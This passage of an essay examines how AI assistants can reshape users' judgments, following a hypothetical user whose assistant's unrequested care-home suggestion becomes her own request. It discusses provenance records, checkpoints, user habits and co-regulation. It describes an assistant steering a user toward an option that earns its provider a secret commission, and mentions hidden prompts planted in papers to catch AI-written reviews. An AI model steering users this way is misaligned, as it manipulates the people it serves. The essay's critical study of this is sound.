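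This is discouraging for Ana, because a chat log is all she has. She could scroll through a month of conversations, think she knew what had happened, and still miss the sentence that mattered. A short entry about where one idea came from might help her more. Most CoTrace users learned something new about their own conversations from its analysis, and Adam Coscia, who helped build DraftMarks, told Georgia Tech that it made him realize "small AI choices can subtly reshape what I'm trying to say".

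A score is riskier than an entry of this kind. In *Plotania*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 hobbyist and emerging writers a program that could display the AI's share of a story as they wrote. The display made them more aware of the AI's contributions, but it also made them anxious, and some avoided the AI's help to keep their scores favorable. One of Hoque and colleagues' writers didn't want to share percentages with readers because they might reduce the work to a number. A percentage wouldn't help Ana anyway, because she could have written 90 percent of the words in her conversations and still taken the main idea from the other 10 percent.

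Designers could also make it easier to remember where an idea came from. Zindulka and colleagues suggest using different colors, animations or parts of the screen for the user's own work and the AI's. They also want an assistant to stick to one role at a time, because current ones tend to add a next step, such as proposing new ideas when someone only asked for proofreading. Ana asked about grab rails and carers, and the assistant added the care home. If it had appeared in a separate box for unrequested suggestions, she might have remembered seeing it there. These are sensible applications of source monitoring theory, but the researchers haven't tested them.

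### Asking for the user's view first

An assistant could also ask Ana what she thinks before it offers anything. If it had asked on the first evening which options she was considering, she would have mentioned rails and carers. Her answer would make it easier to interpret her later request and to judge how far her eventual endorsement had moved from her starting point. Asking first might also protect her thinking, since the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed tended to stop working out their own views once a suggestion appeared.

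Stating a view before using AI evidently doesn't stop people from moving away from it. The evidence comes from two 2026 experiments, though neither was designed to test this. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants had given their opinions weeks before they used biased autocomplete, and their opinions still shifted. Röttger and colleagues' writers usually preferred the model's paragraph even though they had already written their own.

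Ana could see how far her opinion had moved if the assistant showed her first answer next to her current one. The assistant should save her exact words, because she might accept a slightly wrong paraphrase and then defend it, as many of the Swedish voters did with their altered answers.

Asking the user what she wants is most useful before the assistant has suggested anything. If it first asks in April, after suggesting a care home, she will say that she wants one, and the assistant will record its own suggestion as her independent view. Asking early also has a drawback. People sometimes form a preference by stating one, especially when they had no firm view before, so an assistant that insists on an answer may create the opinion it is trying to record. The assistant should make it easy to answer "I don't know yet."

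### Checkpoints for owning a judgment

Records and early questions help to establish where a judgment came from. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) focuses more on whether anyone will answer for it. Ye calls a judgment *unowned* if AI helped shape it and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Ye proposes *judgment ownership checkpoints*. An institution would identify the decisions that matter most, and at each one a person would have to be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting mistakes.

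A checkpoint is mainly a way to strengthen endorsement, because the user has to do much more than give a thumbs-up. It could also strengthen informed consent by making explicit the responsibility that Faden and Beauchamp say comes with authorizing a plan.

Ye argues that a record of AI use can't show whether anyone owns a judgment, and uses peer review as an example. Suppose two reviewers each ask a model for criticisms of a paper and submit the same criticism. The first has checked it against the paper, agrees with it and could defend it to the author. The second couldn't say whether it is true. The log might show the same prompt, reply and pasted sentence for both, because it records what they did on the screen, not what they understood or were willing to answer for. A reviewer can also let a model choose what she should look for and then write every sentence herself, and the log would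 show little AI text.

In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML had one policy that banned language models in reviewing and another that allowed limited help. It used hidden prompts to find apparent violations of the stricter policy, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye accepts that rules about AI use can be useful, but points out that catching someone who used a model doesn't show which judgments that person handed over to it.

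Ye seems right about this, so Ana could still own the decision to choose the care home even if a log proved that it was the assistant's idea. But a checkpoint wouldn't show whose idea it was, because Ana has had a month to collect reasons and would pass easily either way. Asking only for her reasons at a checkpoint might even make her more attached to the home, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest.

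Ye's requirement that the user respond to challenges is therefore the most valuable part. A good challenger would ask what she had ruled out, what would change her mind and what she had learned from anyone other than the assistant. She would find it harder to answer those questions with arguments the assistant supplied.

Ye illustrates the proposal with two cases but doesn't test it in an experiment, so we don't know how well checkpoints would work. Providers could also misuse them to shift blame onto users. Ye cites research on *moral crumple zones*, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A provider could have Ana tick a box saying that she understands and takes responsibility, then point to the box when she learns that the provider was earning a commission. To prevent this, the provider would have to accept responsibility for its part too.

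### Teaching users better habits

Clark's idea of extended cognitive hygiene leaves most of the work to users and their educators. If, as *Extending Minds with Generative AI* argues, people naturally think with tools, it is more useful to teach them which tools to make part of their thinking, and to what extent, than to tell them to stop, which won't work.

The best argument for this approach is that good habits work with every assistant, even one whose provider doesn't want to keep records or ask questions. They require no data collection, and people can start today. They also let users decide which judgments to keep for themselves. Ana may want to do all her own thinking about her mother and none about her phone contract, and a designer couldn't know that in advance. Careful habits could also make all three signals somewhat more reliable, since a user who checks what she reads is more likely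 to mean it when she asks for, approves of or permits something.

Lu, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, developed a Chinese-language questionnaire to measure a skill of this kind. It covers knowing what AI is good and bad at, checking what it produces, and regulating how much it takes part in one's thinking. They distinguish this skill from being good at using AI, because someone can write excellent prompts and still not notice when she should think a problem through alone. In one of their three studies, people who scored higher were more likely to report using AI to support their thinking while staying involved in it.

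All of this evidence is self-reported. Users of biased autocomplete would presumably have said they were monitoring its suggestions, and most denied an influence the experiment had detected. A high score may show that someone values independent thinking without showing that she thinks independently.

Habits that protect a user's own judgment also take effort when people have the least to spare. Ana used the assistant in the evenings, when she was tired, and she had no reason to be alarmed by its suggestion. Checking facts wouldn't have helped, because the reply contained no false claims. It might have helped to write her options on paper or call her brother before she opened the app. But no habit would have revealed the commission that the provider had kept secret.

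### Designing the person and the assistant as one system

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should design alignment into the human-AI system as a whole rather than try to control the AI from outside. They propose doing this through *cognitive co-regulation*, in which the person and the AI continually shape each other's thinking and neither fully controls the outcome. The person would remain responsible for goals, values and judgments that depend on context, while the AI would search, combine information and explore alternatives. They recommend that systems justify their answers, signal uncertainty, draw on diverse sources and prompt users to verify things when the stakes are high.

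Ana's month strongly supports this position. The assistant makes a suggestion, Ana forgets where it came from and repeats it as a request, and the assistant saves the request as a fact about her. An evaluator who tested the assistant's March reply would find nothing wrong, and a friend who listened to Ana's reasoning in April might find nothing wrong either. Only someone who looks at the whole loop can see the problem. A designer could interrupt the loop by having the assistant save the origin of an idea along with the idea. Co-regulation could in principle improve all three signals, because it concerns the process that produces them.

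Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the *mutual information* between their decisions over time. If $H$ is the person's decision and $A$ is the AI's, the standard formula is

$$I(H;A)=\sum_{h,a} p(h,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(h,a)}{p(h)\,p(a)}$$

where $p(h,a)$ is how often the person decides $h$ while the AI decides $a$. If their decisions are unrelated, the result is zero. If each chooses equally often between two options and they always agree, it is one bit, the most it can be with two options.

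The formula gives the same result if $H$ and $A$ trade places, so it can't distinguish a user who follows her assistant from an assistant that has learned to follow its user. This is the distinction that matters for Ana. The result would also be high if both responded to the same good evidence. To find out who was influencing whom, researchers would have to vary the assistant's suggestions at random, as in the autocomplete experiments. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't directly validated their framework and that measuring its main concepts is still an open problem.

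They also consider the objection that ordinary human supervision would be enough if designers chose the right level of automation and helped users trust the system to the right degree. They reply that this assumes the supervisor's judgment is intact, whereas an AI can change the strategies she would use to supervise it.

This reply is persuasive, but it leaves unclear who can still object. Ana's objections would come from a mind that the assistant has helped to shape. Any objection from the assistant would depend on how its provider trained it, and the provider decides how the assistant behaves without being a member of the pair. *Instrumental succession* describes a merger of humans and AI as already under way and warns that a few powerful people and organizations are setting its terms, often without adequate deliberation.

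Gutoreva and colleagues address governance bodies as well as engineers, and they want to preserve people's ability to judge for themselves, so their position leaves room for outsiders to object. They don't say who these outsiders would be or what power they would have. A useful objector would need to see how the user and assistant reached their conclusion, have formed a view without the same assistant, and be able to stop or delay the result. Ana's brother might be able to fill this role in the care home decision, but a provider that steers users would call for a regulator. A ban on secret commissions, which is an external constraint, would protect Ana however well or badly she and the assistant regulated each other. Co-regulation therefore seems more convincing as an addition to outside control than as a replacement for it.

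### Surveillance, friction and the wish to delegate

A log detailed enough to trace Ana's idea would also contain her mother's falls, her finances and how tired she was. Hoque and colleagues worry that publishers could require writers to use HaLLMark and then use it to police them, and they mention similar criticism of Turnitin, which schools use to check students' work. Ye describes interviews with journalists in Chinese newsrooms who were reluctant to discuss their use of AI because colleagues might think they were lazy. If employers treated logs as evidence of laziness, people would have good reason to switch to private tools that don't keep logs.

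HaLLMark lets writers edit their own histories. This protects the writer, but a publisher can't be sure that the history is complete. Ana mainly needs a record for herself, so she should control it and be able to delete it. A regulator who suspected the provider of steering her would instead need the instructions that the provider gave the assistant. The provider could keep those without storing anything about Ana's family.

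Questions that slow people down are easy to ignore. The warning in Röttger and colleagues' follow-up and the repeated reminders in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments had little effect. Even people who read the questions may resent them. One academic reviewer who saw DraftMarks said "this seems like extra work". If the assistant asked Ana such a question every evening, she would probably learn to dismiss it without reading it. The assistant should therefore save these questions for decisions that are hard to reverse.

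Some people would rather not be asked at all. Lu and colleagues think a person can use AI and delegate to it without losing her autonomy, as long as she can decide when its help is appropriate. A user who lets an assistant choose her hotel can own the decision to rely on it, as she might own the decision to trust an accountant, without being able to defend the choice of hotel. Providers could respect this by letting users turn off questions for whole categories of decisions. The argument is weaker when the result affects someone else, as it will Ana's mother.

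### What this would mean for Ana

The evidence is strongest for records that are easy to read, though it comes from small studies of writing. The case for asking early and for checkpoints rests more on reasoning than on studies. All three would take little effort to try in Ana's case.

On the first evening in March, the assistant asks Ana which options she is considering and saves her answer in her own words. Its reply covers rails and carers, and separately mentions the care home as a suggestion she didn't ask for. If the assistant saves anything about the home, it notes that it raised the idea itself and that Ana didn't take it up.

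When she asks for the email four weeks later, the assistant drafts it immediately, because an inquiry doesn't commit her to anything. Above the draft, it adds one line with the date it first suggested a home and the options she had listed before that. The DraftMarks results suggest a line in the right place would help her more than a link to the whole conversation.

The residence agreement deserves more care. Before helping with it, the assistant asks Ana to write down, on her own, why a home is better than carers and what would change her mind. It also suggests that she show her answer to someone who hasn't discussed the matter with an assistant. She takes it to her brother, who asks what a night carer would cost. If she knows, and still prefers the home, she can sign that afternoon and tell him that the assistant's idea in March was a good one. If she realizes she never looked into it,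 she can ask the home for another week.
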